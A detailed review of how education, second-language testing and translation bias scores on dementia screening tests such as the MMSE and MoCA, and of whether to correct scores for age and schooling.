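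The Granarolo researchers examined people for dementia only if they scored 28 or lower, and they warned that differential item functioning (DIF) is especially troublesome in two-stage studies like theirs. A biased question at the first stage affects who is examined and therefore who can be diagnosed. A threshold of 28 misses few cases, but a threshold of 24 could miss more, especially among highly educated people.

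In a Brazilian survey of 2,734 people aged 65 and over, 27 of the 30 MMSE questions met at least one of three statistical criteria for DIF by schooling, but only 13 met all three. Two thirds of the participants had four years of school or fewer, including 16% who were illiterate or had no formal education. Some of the subtractions appeared to favour people with less schooling, the reverse of what Jones and Gallo found for the first subtraction.

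In *The Mini-Mental State Examination in a Chinese Population*, Andersson and Luo (2023) found that 14 MMSE questions worked differently by level of education, and five by age, among 8,974 people aged 60 and over. They advised researchers to account for these differences when using the MMSE in Chinese populations.

A Hong Kong analysis of the MoCA flagged fewer tasks. *Reliability coefficients for multiple group item response theory models* (2022) describes this earlier work by Luo, Andersson and two colleagues on 1,873 older people, 45% of whom had no formal education. Three tasks, worth 3 of the MoCA's 30 points in total, worked differently for people with and without schooling: copying the cube, placing the numbers on the clock and setting its hands.

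Only the cube is also among the four tasks on which White and colleagues found a difference between more and less schooled Americans. However, White and colleagues looked for tasks on which the groups performed differently, while a DIF analysis identifies tasks on which the groups differ by more or less than their overall ability would predict. If people without schooling did worse on the subtractions but just as badly on the rest of the test, the subtractions would have no DIF.

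### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Jones and Gallo flagged six tasks, which is similar to Granarolo's six bundles. Their 1.6% is an estimate of how much the flagged tasks changed the gap between groups, whereas the Italian, Brazilian and Chinese figures are counts of questions. A test can contain many slightly biased questions and still give nearly the right difference between the groups' averages.

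The number of questions flagged also depends on the sample size and the criterion for DIF. Borsboom (2006), in *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?*, points out that DIF is a matter of degree, and that a question is almost never exactly equally hard for two groups. With enough participants, a significance test would probably flag every question in every test. Borsboom compared five analyses that used different methods on the same MMSE answers from English and Spanish speakers. All five gave the same result for only 9 of 21 questions, of which five were classified as fair and four as biased.

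The range of schooling in a sample also matters. A comparison between people who left school at 14 and people who finished high school can't reveal much about reading or holding a pencil, because nearly everyone in both groups learned these skills. The Brazilian and Hong Kong samples included many people who had never been to school. The American sample probably had few, and a broad "low education" group would have mixed them with people who could read and write well. The estimate of 1.6% is therefore weak evidence about people with no schooling.

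The choice of anchors can change the number of flagged questions and the direction of the bias. For example, little schooling might make subtraction somewhat harder and writing much harder. With fair anchors, both tasks would then show DIF against people with little schooling, but if writing is an anchor, the model underestimates their ability, and subtraction can seem to favour them. This might explain the odd result for subtraction in Brazil, where only three questions passed all the criteria (naming the month, repeating the word "vase" and repeating a phrase), leaving very few possible anchors.

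Biases in opposite directions can also cancel out. In the English and Spanish data, some questions favoured one group and some the other, so the total score was almost unbiased between the languages. Borsboom warns that removing the four questions that all five analyses identified as biased could make the total more biased, because it would disturb this balance. A machine-learning model that learns a separate weight for each question could also disturb it.

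Cancellation is less likely to explain Jones and Gallo's small estimate. All six tasks they listed were harder for people with little schooling, so those effects add together. The estimate is small mainly because each effect was small compared with a large gap in measured ability.

Even where effects cancel in the group average, they don't cancel for each person. Someone who fails the questions that are unfair to their group gains nothing from an easier question they would have passed anyway. Borsboom therefore sets a stricter standard for tests used to make decisions about individuals than for research that compares averages. Gibbons and colleagues found this difference between averages and individual scores in a 44-picture naming test that 1,755 older people took in English or Spanish. Adjusting for DIF by both language and schooling barely changed the group averages, but it changed about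 2% of individual scores by more than the test's typical measurement error.

Bias by schooling also distorts comparisons within a language group. Borsboom suggests that answers to "What state are we in?" may depend partly on education. If so, two Spanish speakers with equal cognitive ability can get different scores because one had more schooling. An apparent link between MMSE scores and another trait, such as alcohol consumption, may then be due to a link between that trait and schooling.

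### Bias that all the questions share

A DIF analysis can't detect a bias that affects every question equally. Suppose a lack of schooling lowers performance on every question by as much as losing k units of ability would. The ability estimated from the answers is then the true ability minus k. Among people with equal estimates, group no longer predicts the answer to any question, so c and d are zero for every question. The analysis finds no DIF, and the entire bias appears as a difference in ability.

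A bias shared by all the questions is plausible. A person who never sat a school test may be less used to answering a stranger's questions on demand, guessing when unsure or taking seriously a task with no obvious purpose. Being unused to any of these could lower scores across the whole test. Choosing anchors carefully doesn't solve the problem, because an anchor must be free of the shared bias, and researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether a question is.

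The 1.6% that Jones and Gallo found is therefore the share of the education gap that comes from some questions being more biased than others, not the share that comes from bias overall. Their result is good evidence that a few unfair questions did not create the gap in their sample, but the gap could still be partly real and partly due to bias across the whole test.

*Health literacy and performance on the Mini-Mental State Examination* shows how hard it is to choose between these explanations. The study covered new members of Medicare managed-care plans, aged 65 and over, in four American cities. Health literacy, the ability to read and use medical information, was related to scores even on parts of the MMSE that shouldn't depend directly on reading, such as recalling three words. The researchers took this as a sign of true differences in cognitive functioning and warned that adjusting scores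 for literacy might hide them.

However, a shared bias would produce the same pattern. School gives people years of practice at memorising words, so word recall may depend on education more than it appears to. In the small Catanduva study, illiterate people remembered fewer words than literate people but just as many pictures, which fits this explanation.

Researchers can find a shared bias only by comparing the scores with a measure that doesn't have it. In *Low education is a genuine risk factor for accelerated cognitive decline*, Schmand, Jonker and colleagues (1997) asked whether biased screening tests could explain why studies find more dementia among people with little education. They looked for an unbiased measure in two Dutch population surveys. In one, of 1,774 people, they used the percentage of learned words that a person later recalled. Someone who learns ten words and recalls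 five scores 50%, as does someone who learns six and recalls three. A handicap that reduces learning and recall in the same proportion therefore doesn't change the percentage.

Retention was still disproportionately low among older people with little education, and Schmand and colleagues concluded that low education is a genuine risk factor for dementia. Their measure removes only a proportional handicap. If school also teaches people ways to remember words over a delay, such as grouping them by meaning, retention would be biased too. But younger people with little education should also have that disadvantage, so real decline explains a shortfall concentrated among older people somewhat better.

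## Studies of people tested in a second language or a translation

A Spanish speaker in Texas might take the MMSE in English, in a Spanish version, or through an interpreter. In English, the person has to understand and respond in what may be their weaker language. A Spanish version avoids this, but translation may have made some questions easier or harder. With an interpreter, the difficulty also depends on the words the interpreter chooses.

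Testing people in a second language and testing them in a translation can change an item's difficulty in opposite directions. The MMSE item that asks people to repeat "no ifs, ands, or buts" is unusually hard for those who take the test in English as a second language and unusually easy for those who take it in Spanish.

### Taking the test in a second language

Milman, Faroqi-Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Mini-Mental State Examination Performance*, compared healthy bilingual adults with people of similar age, sex, region and years of schooling who spoke only English. All the bilinguals used both languages regularly and said they were comfortable being assessed in English.

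In Utah, 16 Spanish-English bilinguals averaged 25.4 on the MMSE and 16 matched English speakers averaged 28.7, although both groups had about 15 years of school. Three bilinguals and no English speakers scored below 24. The share who could repeat "no ifs, ands, or buts" was 69 percentage points lower among the bilinguals. The gap was 33 percentage points for following a multistep spoken command and 25 for naming the county.

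In Maryland, 14 people whose first language was Hindi or another Indian language averaged 28.8, against 29.5 for their matched group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had almost 20 years of education and had started learning English at about age 6, compared with about 15 for the Utah bilinguals. Even so, their success rate on the phrase was 29 percentage points lower than their matched group's.

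Scores on a short picture-naming test in English accounted for 67% of the variation in MMSE scores among the Utah bilinguals and 42% among those in Maryland. On a test of visual puzzles, neither bilingual group did significantly worse than its matched group. Both results suggest that limited English, rather than weaker thinking, lowered the bilinguals' MMSE scores. But the groups were small enough that the puzzle test could have missed a real difference, and the Maryland bilinguals averaged 28.7 out of 36 on it, compared with 32.5 for the English speakers.

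Correcting for schooling can't close a gap between groups with equal schooling. When Milman and colleagues applied a published formula that adjusts for age and education, the gap in Utah grew from 3.3 points to 4.5. The formula predicts higher scores for younger people, and the bilinguals were younger.

Results for the MoCA are similar. *Bilingual Spanish-English speakers' performance on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) in English* reports that 101 healthy bilinguals aged 25 to 76 scored below the developers' norms on the English version. Proficiency in English significantly predicted their total scores, but age, education in English and socioeconomic status did not.

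These samples are small, and large dementia cohorts also include few people tested in a second language. Hoang, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mismatch on Mini Mental State Examination Scores*, combined ADNI with the Health and Aging Brain Study – Health Disparities (HABS-HD), an American cohort that includes many Mexican Americans. Of 4,734 participants, only 80 (1.7%) had taken the MMSE in a language other than their first.

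This mismatch lowered scores less in people with more schooling. In the researchers' model, each extra year of school reduced this loss by about 0.7% of the score, or 0.2 points for someone who would otherwise score 28. The effect would therefore differ by about 1.6 points between people with 8 and 16 years of school.

The sample of 80 people, 32 from ADNI and 48 from HABS-HD, is large enough to detect a trend like this but not to establish its cause. If the ADNI group had more schooling, as seems likely, the trend could partly reflect other differences between the cohorts, such as first language or age at migration. Hoang and colleagues found no sign that the effect varied with diagnosis, but 80 people across three diagnoses are too few to rule out such variation.

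The sample of 80 people is also too small to give a usable error rate. If 40 of them were unimpaired and 4 of those 40 scored below the cutoff, the false positive rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 24%.

A person's first language is also not always their stronger one. In *Characterization of Bilingual Mexican Americans among a Community Dwelling Cohort*, which also uses HABS-HD, 497 of 890 Mexican Americans described themselves as bilingual. Someone who spoke Spanish at home as a child but went to school in English would count as mismatched if tested in English and matched if tested in Spanish, even if their English is now much better.

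### How translation changes a question

Translating a question can preserve its meaning but make it easier. The MMSE asks people to repeat "no ifs, ands, or buts", and one Spanish version uses "no hay peros que valgan". Borsboom, who speaks no Spanish, expected to find the Spanish phrase easier to repeat than the English. Morales-Ortiz and Peña-Cardenas (2019), in *DIF in the Spanish Version of the Verbal Selective Reminding Test*, note that some Spanish versions of the MMSE translate the words, while others use a phrase chosen to have equally awkward consonant clusters.

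*Characteristic differences in the mini-mental state examination used in Asian countries* (Shim, Yang and colleagues, 2017) compares MMSE versions from 11 places. For the phrase that the person tested must repeat, the mainland Chinese version uses a tongue-twister about forty-four stone lions, the Korean version uses a proverb, and the Taiwanese version lets the examiner pick any sentence. The item is worth one point in each version, but is unlikely to be equally hard in all three.

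Spelling "world" backwards depends on the writing system. Chinese characters don't spell out a word letter by letter, and the versions from China and Taiwan use only the subtractions. In the Japanese version, people reverse the five syllables of "Fujinoyama" (Mount Fuji). Singapore and Malaysia kept the English word, so the task there also tests English spelling. Shim and colleagues concluded that scores for attention and calculation (5 points) and for repetition (1 point) may not be comparable between Asian countries.

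Back-translation, a common way to check a translation by translating it back into the original language, doesn't catch every problem. Mirza, Waheed and Waheed (2022), in *A new tool for assessing the cultural adaptation of cognitive tests*, examined an Urdu MMSE whose translators had used this method. They judged that 5 of its 20 questions needed more work. The question about the season could be understood as "What weather is this?", and the phrase people had to repeat was a word-for-word translation with no meaning in Urdu. People were also asked to spell the English word "world" backwards, though they could recite the days of the week in reverse instead.

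Yet an earlier study of 100 people with dementia and 300 healthy people had found this Urdu version reliable and valid. Dementia usually lowers scores on many questions, so a test can detect it even if a few are faulty. The same faults could matter more for mild impairment, where a point or two can decide the result.

In the MoCA, the hardest task to translate is listing words that begin with F. Chinese has no units equivalent to letters, so the Taiwanese version described in *Development of a simple screening tool for determining cognitive status* asks for fruits. *The Beijing version of the montreal cognitive assessment* asks for animals. People then search their memory by meaning instead of by sound or spelling. According to the MoCA recommendations in *Developing guidelines for the translation and cultural adaptation*, listing members of a category works just as well. Even if it detects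 impairment equally well, naming eleven animals may not be as hard as naming eleven words that begin with F.

Small changes in wording can also give away an answer. The official Spanish MoCA had "carnation" as the fourth word to remember and "red" as the fifth. In *Validation of the Argentine version of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment Test (MOCA)*, Argentine researchers explain that they replaced "carnation" with "daisy" because people associate carnations with red.

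A poor translation can widen the gap between people with more and less schooling. *Chinese-Language Montreal Cognitive Assessment for Cantonese or Mandarin Speakers*, which presents another Chinese version, reports that three existing versions followed the English instructions so literally that they sounded unnatural. The new version's developers considered these instructions especially hard for people with little or no formal education.

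### Comparing the English and Spanish MMSE question by question

The five analyses Borsboom compared used answers from older people in northern Manhattan. All five found differential item functioning (DIF) in the same four questions. The season, state and city were harder for Spanish speakers to name, and the phrase was easier for them to repeat. None found DIF in the questions on the year, month and day of the week, the serial sevens or the pentagons. Serial sevens and the pentagons are among the tasks most closely linked to schooling, so a test that is fair across two languages can still be unfair to people who left school early.

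The analyses disagree about how much the biased questions matter. Morales, Flowers and colleagues (2006), in *Item and Scale Differential Functioning of the Mini-Mental State Exam*, studied 1,578 people, 665 of whom took the test in Spanish. They found differential item functioning (DIF) in nine questions but none in the total score, and concluded that total scores were comparable between the languages. Jones (2006), in *Identification of measurement differences between English and Spanish language versions*, found DIF in 12 of 21 questions and concluded that it accounted for two thirds of the difference in estimated ability between the language groups.

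Both could be right if the language groups differed little to begin with, as men and women probably did in Jones and Gallo's data. The choice of method may also have mattered. Biased questions seem to explain much more of the difference between languages, at two thirds, than of the difference between levels of schooling, where Jones and Gallo attributed 1.6% of the gap to DIF. A translation changes particular questions, whereas a lack of schooling may affect the whole test, and DIF analysis can't detect an effect on the whole test.

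Researchers have also found differences between the languages in other tests. In *Using the MoCA-SA with Spanish-Speaking Older Adults*, Piedra, Iveniuk and colleagues (2023) looked for questions that worked consistently across language groups in a MoCA adapted for an American survey, and built a shorter version from them. *Do Neuropsychological Tests Have the Same Meaning in Spanish Speakers* covers a longer set of tests that 2,664 people without dementia took in Manhattan. The tests measured the same four broad abilities in English and Spanish but met only some of the conditions for comparing scores directly.

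### Interpreters and missing answers

An interpreter has to solve all these translation problems on the spot, and two interpreters may solve them differently. One might repeat a list of words exactly, while another adds an explanation that makes the words easier to remember. There is little evidence about how this affects scores. The closest large study comes from China, where interviewers often did the translating themselves.

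Gross, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language, literacy, and sensory impairments and missing cognitive test scores*, analysed data from 9,755 people aged 60 and over in a national survey of ageing. The survey's 32 test questions were prepared only in Mandarin, but interviewers conducted about half of the interviews in a local dialect, translating as they went. Some also used a local translator.

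On average, 13% of the scores for a question were missing, but 32% were missing for the serial sevens, 50% for writing a sentence and 65% for naming a cactus from a description, a plant that many people in China would have little reason to know. People with low fluency were more likely than confirmed Mandarin speakers to have missing scores on 26 of the 32 questions. Illiteracy raised the odds of a missing score on 31 questions, poor hearing on 22 and poor eyesight on 11. For writing a sentence, people who could not read had about 12 times the odds of a missing score.

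The recorded scores showed almost no bias by language. Between confirmed Mandarin speakers and people who probably did not speak it, only one question (naming the city) had statistically significant differential item functioning (DIF), and the effect was negligible. Sixteen questions showed DIF by literacy, but adjusting for this DIF hardly changed overall scores.

Gross and colleagues warned that missing scores may have hidden bias in the questions, since people who struggled most with a question often had no score for it, and they did not conclude that the questions were fair. The analysis found no differential item functioning (DIF) by literacy even in a task that required people to read a command, which makes the warning more convincing. The researchers also had to infer most people's language from the interview and the region, and any mistakes would tend to make the language groups look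 more alike.

Missing scores can bias a dataset even when every question is fair. In an invented group of 200 people who speak little Mandarin, half have good memories and a 90% chance of passing a recall question, and half have poor memories and a 50% chance. If everyone answered, 140 (70%) would pass. In this example, however, 10 of the people with good memories and 50 of those with poor memories don't answer.

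| Treatment of the missing answers | Passes | People counted | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers | 140 | 200 | 70% |
| Leave out those who did not answer | 106 | 140 | 76% |
| Count missing answers as wrong | 106 | 200 | 53% |

Leaving out people with missing answers makes the group look healthier than it is and removes half of those with poor memories. Counting the missing answers as wrong makes the group look much sicker. An analysis of the 140 answers for differential item functioning (DIF) would find none, because people of equal ability still have equal chances of passing. Researchers can try to estimate the missing answers from a person's other answers, but someone who missed most of the test because of language has few other answers to use.

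Scorers usually count "don't know" as a wrong answer, but Gross and colleagues treated it as missing because interviewers had recorded the reasons for missing answers inconsistently. It is therefore often impossible to tell from the data whether a person had forgotten the answer or had not understood the question.

### Separating language from schooling, migration and culture

The best way to isolate the effect of language would be to test the same bilingual people in both languages, in random order and with different words to remember each time. None of these studies did that, but Briceño, Mehdipanah and colleagues (2021) came closest in *Bilingualism, assessment language, and the Montreal Cognitive Assessment in Mexican Americans*. They gave the MoCA to 547 Mexican Americans aged 65 and over in and around Corpus Christi, Texas, of whom 58% were about equally comfortable in English and Spanish.

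The balanced bilinguals who took the test in Spanish scored four points lower than those who took it in English. But participants chose the language themselves, and 88.6% chose English, so only about 36 people were tested in Spanish. In this group, education outside the United States was associated with a score 4.4 points higher. The low scorers may have gone to school in English and had little practice at school-like tasks in Spanish, but the group is too small to confirm this.

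By contrast, a larger study of Mexican Americans, *The relationship between education level and Mini Mental State Examination domains* (Matallana and Reyes-Ortiz, 2011), found that Spanish speakers had higher MMSE scores than English speakers after statistical adjustment. The Spanish speakers averaged 4.1 years of school and the English speakers 7.4. The Spanish version may have been easier, people who migrated may have been healthier than average, or a year of school may have meant something different in Mexico and in Texas. Adjusting for the number of years can't distinguish these explanations. In the Bronx, however, scores on the English and Spanish versions of the MoCA did not differ significantly after adjustment for schooling.

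Comparisons that involve less migration are somewhat more informative. In Spain, *Cut-off Scores of a Brief Neuropsychological Battery (NBACE) for Spanish Individual Adults* tested people in either Catalan or Spanish. Some scores differed, but most of the cutoffs were similar. Differences were larger in *A cross-cultural study of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment*, which compared English, German, French and Greek versions of a MoCA for people with hearing loss. Average scores differed by up to 2.6 points, and language group accounted for about 7% of the variation after adjustment for age, sex and education. That 7% includes the effects of culture and any differences in recruitment, as well as language.

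Culture can matter even when the language is the same. Morales-Ortiz and Peña-Cardenas read the same 12 Spanish words to healthy people in Spain, Mexico and Texas, matched for age, sex and schooling. After the first reading, 64% of the Spaniards recalled "oído" (ear), compared with about 35% of each other group. The Mexicans and Texans recalled "pollo" (chicken) more often than the Spaniards did. Most of the other words showed little or no differential item functioning (DIF).

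Better language records would make it easier to separate the effects of language from those of schooling. *Addressing language challenges in bilingual neuropsychological assessments* reports that the American Alzheimer's research centres have no standard protocol for testing people who speak both English and Spanish. A centre in South Texas therefore measured language proficiency directly in 66 participants. Those who took the tests in English had stronger English than the others, both by their own rating and on the objective measure. A dataset that records only first language and years of school can't show whether people were tested in the language they knew best.

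## Whether low scores reflect bias or real risk, and whether to correct them

A woman who left school at ten and scores 22 on the MMSE may be healthy and have lost points only on tasks that resemble schoolwork. But people with little schooling develop dementia more often, so her schooling also makes it more likely that she is ill. Adding points to her score would correct for the schoolwork-like tasks, but it would also hide her higher risk of dementia.

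### A causal model of the score

*Should Cognitive Screening Tests Be Corrected for Age and Education?* (Piccininni, Rohmann and colleagues, 2022) sets out this problem as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Its four variables are age, education, cognitive impairment and test score. Arrows run from age and education to impairment, because both affect the risk of dementia, and from all three to the score.

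Low scores and impairment go together for three reasons. Impairment lowers the score, and old age and a lack of schooling each lower it directly and also make impairment more likely. A raw score therefore partly reflects a person's age and schooling, which themselves help predict dementia.

The researchers turned the graph into a linear model of the score:

score = β₀ + β₁ × age + β₂ × education + β₃ × impairment + ε

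Impairment is 1 for impaired people and 0 for everyone else, so β₃ is the number of points that impairment adds, which is negative. Age lowers the score (β₁ is negative) and education raises it (β₂ is positive). The last term, ε, is random variation that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A separate equation gives the probability of impairment, p, before anyone takes the test:

log(p / (1 − p)) = γ₀ + γ₁ × age + γ₂ × education

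If age raises the risk, γ₁ is positive, and if education lowers it, γ₂ is negative.

The corrected score, Z, compares a person with unimpaired people of the same age and education. It is the raw score minus the average score of those people, divided by σ:

Z = (score − (β₀ + β₁ × age + β₂ × education)) / σ

Putting the first equation into this one leaves Z = (β₃ × impairment + ε) / σ. Age and education have dropped out.

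With corrected scores, a randomly chosen impaired person scores lower than a randomly chosen unimpaired one when β₃ + ε₁ is less than ε₀, where ε₁ is the impaired person's random variation and ε₀ the unimpaired person's. The AUC is the probability that this happens. The difference ε₀ − ε₁ follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ√2, so:

AUC of the corrected score = Φ(|β₃| / (σ√2))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The AUC depends only on how far impairment lowers the score, relative to the random variation. If impairment lowers the score by six points and σ is three points, the drop is two standard deviations and the AUC is Φ(1.41), or about 0.92. The AUC stays at 0.92 no matter how strongly schooling predicts dementia.

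### When raw scores rank people better

With raw scores, the impaired person scores lower when:

β₁ × (age difference) + β₂ × (education difference) + β₃ < ε₀ − ε₁

Each difference is the impaired person's value minus the unimpaired person's. If impaired people are usually older and have less schooling, the first two terms are usually negative, which makes the condition easier to meet. If the groups have the same average age and schooling, these terms are positive as often as negative, so they only add noise.

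This invented example leaves out age. Impairment lowers the score by 6 points, each year of school raises it by 0.3 points, and σ is 3. Years of school are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 in both groups.

| Average schooling of impaired people | AUC, raw score | AUC, corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Same as unimpaired people | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 2.5 years less | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 5 years less | 0.94 | 0.92 |

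Correcting scores for education makes them more accurate at detecting dementia if schooling is unrelated to dementia, but less accurate if the two are strongly related. At some strength of relation between these extremes, the benefit of removing noise equals the harm of discarding information, so correction has no net effect.

Piccininni and colleagues describe age and education as causes of impairment, but the raw score would have the same advantage if age and education only predicted impairment. For example, childhood poverty could both shorten a person's schooling and damage their health. Less schooling would then predict dementia, even though more schooling would not protect against it.

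To get realistic values, the researchers used OASIS-1, a public collection of American brain scans and clinical data. It includes 198 people aged 60 and over who had a full clinical assessment, half of them impaired. Clinicians judged impairment without using cognitive test scores, so a low MMSE score could not have produced the diagnosis. Each year of education was associated with 0.21 more MMSE points and about 11% lower odds of impairment. Impairment lowered the score by 4.4 points and σ was 3.0, which gives an AUC of about 0.85 for the corrected score. The raw score's AUC was 0.017 higher.

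Even this small advantage is probably an overestimate. The researchers assumed that years of schooling had a standard deviation of about 5.3. That is impossible for these data, because the recorded values ranged from 8 to 18 years and averaged 13.8. With a standard deviation of 3 years, the same equations give a difference of about 0.007. The model also omits the MMSE's maximum score of 30, which many healthy people nearly reach.

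Piccininni and colleagues cite earlier studies of real patients in which correcting scores on the MMSE and similar tests left the tests' accuracy unchanged or made it worse. Huppert and colleagues found no gain from correction in their British survey.

### How correction redistributes the errors

The AUC does not show who is misclassified. In *Consequences of age and education correction of cognitive screening tests*, Wischmann, Logroscino and colleagues (2024) simulated MoCA screening of Italians aged 55 to 89 to examine the errors within each group. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the causal model. They took the population's age and schooling from official statistics and the average scores of healthy people from Italian norms. In the simulation, MCI lowered everyone's score by 5.1 points and dementia by 10.7.

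The raw score again had a higher AUC than the corrected score for telling MCI from normal cognition (0.925 against 0.893). The researchers then chose separate cutoffs for raw and corrected scores, each flagging about 16% of all unimpaired people.

| Group | MCI missed, raw | False positives, raw | MCI missed, corrected | False positives, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 15% | 16% | 22% | 16% |
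| Aged 55–59, university education | 70% | 1% | 22% | 16% |
| Aged 85–89, primary school or less | 2% | 65% | 22% | 16% |

With raw scores, the test flags almost two thirds of healthy people in the oldest, least schooled group. Correction cuts this to 16% and greatly reduces missed cases among younger graduates. But overall, the corrected test misses 22% of MCI cases instead of 15%, because most people with MCI are in the older and less schooled groups, where the raw score flags nearly everyone with MCI.

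In the oldest, least schooled group, a positive raw result multiplies the odds of MCI by only about 1.5, while a positive corrected result multiplies them by almost 5. A doctor who already knows the patient's age and schooling therefore learns much more from the corrected result.

Whether the extra missed cases are acceptable depends on the purpose of the screening. Wischmann and colleagues recommend raw scores if finding a case is equally valuable at any age and level of schooling. If people in every group should have the same chance of each type of error, they recommend corrected scores, which meet a fairness standard called equalized odds. Corrected cutoffs should also stay accurate for longer as better-educated generations grow old, provided that the scores of people with a given age, schooling and diagnosis don't change.

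The error rates are perfectly even because the simulation assumes that MCI lowers everyone's score by the same number of points and that random variation is the same for everyone. If people with little schooling have fewer points left to lose, correction could even out the false positives while the test still missed more cases in that group.

The raw score's advantage also depends on a strong link between schooling and illness. The simulation assumes that each further level of education roughly halves the prevalence of both MCI and dementia, an estimate from an older study of two municipalities near Ravenna. In *Socioeconomic inequalities in dementia risk among a French population-based cohort*, people with only primary education developed dementia at 1.6 times the rate of those with secondary education or more. This suggests a weaker link, though it compares rates of new cases rather than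 prevalence. If the link is also weaker in Italy than the simulation assumes, the raw score's advantage would be smaller.

Fiala, in *Demographic Adjustment is Not Demographic Correction*, a simulation presented to NACC, varied the amount of bias and the amount of real risk separately. Measurement bias lowered the scores of a less educated group by up to one standard deviation, and impairment was up to 1.75 times as common in that group as in a more educated one. Because the scores were simulated, Fiala could compare them with a "true score" free of measurement bias. These are the average results for the less educated group:

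| Score | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 81% | 80% | 80% |
| Raw score | 82% | 68% | 71% |
| Adjusted for education | 74% | 78% | 77% |

Adjustment raised the specificity almost to that of the true score, but it missed more impaired people. Across both groups, accuracy was 77% with raw scores and 78% with adjusted scores. Adjustment helped most when measurement bias was large, and was more likely to do harm when the groups differed greatly in risk.

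Some of the cases were missed because Fiala calculated the norms from a sample that included impaired people, whereas Piccininni and colleagues compared each person only with unimpaired people. When impairment was 1.75 times as common in the less educated group, the impaired people's scores lowered that group's average, and the adjustment corrected the whole shortfall as if it were bias. This made adjusted scores 0.08 standard deviations too high for everyone in that group and 0.08 too low for everyone in the other. Real norms can have the same fault if the sample includes people with undiagnosed dementia.

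### Using the score, age and schooling together

A third option is to estimate each person's probability of impairment from the score, age and schooling jointly. Piccininni and colleagues think this is the sensible way to predict impairment, since each variable carries information that the others lack, but they compared only raw and corrected scores. In their model, the joint estimate is:

log odds of impairment = γ₀ + γ₁ × age + γ₂ × education + (β₃ / σ) × Z − β₃² / (2σ²)

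The first three terms are the risk before the test, and the other two are the evidence from the corrected score. Schooling is now used both to estimate how well the person should have done if healthy and to set the risk that the score then raises or lowers.

With the OASIS-1 values, the equation gives these results for two people aged 75 who both score 25 on the MMSE:

| | 8 years of school | 16 years of school |
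|---|---|---|
| Probability of impairment before the test | 65% | 43% |
| Average score if unimpaired | 27.6 | 29.3 |
| Corrected score | −0.87 | −1.42 |
| Probability of impairment after the test | 70% | 68% |

The probabilities are high because half the sample was impaired. The person with more schooling has a clearly worse corrected score but also started with a lower risk, and the two differences almost cancel. As a result, people in OASIS-1 with the same raw score had similar chances of being impaired, whatever their schooling, which is why the raw score did well there.

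The effects of schooling on scores and on risk may not cancel elsewhere. If schooling had a larger effect on scores or a smaller one on risk, the person with 16 years of school would be more likely to be impaired than the other person. If neither age nor schooling predicted impairment, the joint estimate would rank people exactly as the corrected score does. A joint estimate can adapt to each of these cases, and if the model is right, no other way of combining score, age and schooling can achieve a higher AUC.

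Fiala's results support combining the score with risk. A weighted average of the education-adjusted score and a profile of each person's risk factors was more accurate than even the true score. Correcting the scores for the risk profile, so that people at high risk had to score lower to count as impaired, lowered accuracy from 77% for raw scores to 66%. Both results come from simulated risk profiles, and Fiala had not yet built one from real medical data.

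Joint estimates don't equalize error rates across education groups, though. If people with little schooling really are at higher risk, a single probability threshold will usually flag a larger share of the healthy people in that group than of healthy people with more schooling. In OASIS-1, the joint estimate would rank people almost as the raw score does, so its false positives would be unequal in much the same way. A clinic could use a different threshold for each group, but it would lose some of the overall accuracy that was the reason for using the joint estimate.

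The joint estimate also needs a reliable figure for the link between schooling and impairment, and findings on that link differ. *Is educational attainment protective against developing dementia?*, a study of twins, cites one review in which 58% of studies supported a link between low education and dementia, and a later one in which 73% did. If the diagnoses behind such a figure depend on tests biased against people with little schooling, the estimate counts that bias as risk.

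### Whether schooling itself changes cognition or dementia risk

Researchers can predict dementia from schooling without knowing why the two are linked, but they need to know why to interpret a low score. A lack of schooling might lower a person's real ability, leave the brain more vulnerable to disease, or only reflect a disadvantage that came before school.

*Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues, 2020) reviewed long-term studies and concluded that schooling improves cognitive ability but has a negligible link to how fast ability declines in old age. *Education may not be protective in old age afterall* (2025), a news item from the MRC CBU in Cambridge, reports the same pattern in a meta-analysis across 33 countries and attributes it mainly to stable differences from early life, such as genes, that also affect how long people stay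 in school. Both conflict with the Dutch study by Schmand and colleagues, who inferred from word retention that people with little education decline faster.

Lövdén and colleagues explain the link between education and dementia by a threshold. Suppose two women score 28 and 25 for ability at age 65, each loses half a point a year, and neither can live independently below 20. The first reaches the threshold at 81 and the second at 75. Schooling could therefore delay dementia by years without slowing the decline. Part of the gap in scores would then reflect a real difference in how much ability people can lose before reaching the threshold, rather than bias or present disease.

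Researchers can use changes in school-leaving laws to test whether schooling is the cause. In 1972 England, Scotland and Wales raised the leaving age from 15 to 16 for everyone born on or after 1 September 1957. People born just before and just after that date should be alike in most other ways, so a sudden difference between them in later life is probably due to the law.

Gorman (2023), in *Does schooling have lasting effects on cognitive function?*, found that staying in school until 16 improved working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it, by a third to a half of a standard deviation. Gorman found little evidence of an effect on verbal fluency or numerical ability. These outcomes were measured at ages 48 to 60, so the results show that an effect can last for decades, but not that it lasts into old age. Some of the improvement could also come from greater ease with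 tests.

The same law may have reduced dementia. Barcellos, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Education reduces dementia incidence and mitigates genetic risk*, using the UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 volunteers. They identified dementia mainly from hospital and death records. By the end of 2022, when the first people affected by the law were 65, about 0.5% of those born before the cutoff date had a diagnosis. They estimated that the law lowered the rate by 0.20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.40).

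The size of this effect isn't credible. Barcellos and colleagues estimated that, among people who left school by 18, one more year of school cut the dementia rate by 0.88 percentage points, which is more than the 0.61% rate among those born before the cutoff date. They attribute this to chance, since dementia is rare at that age, and ask readers to trust the direction of the effect but not its size. The interval, from 0.15 to 1.76, excludes zero, but an estimate inflated this much by chance is also weaker evidence about the direction.

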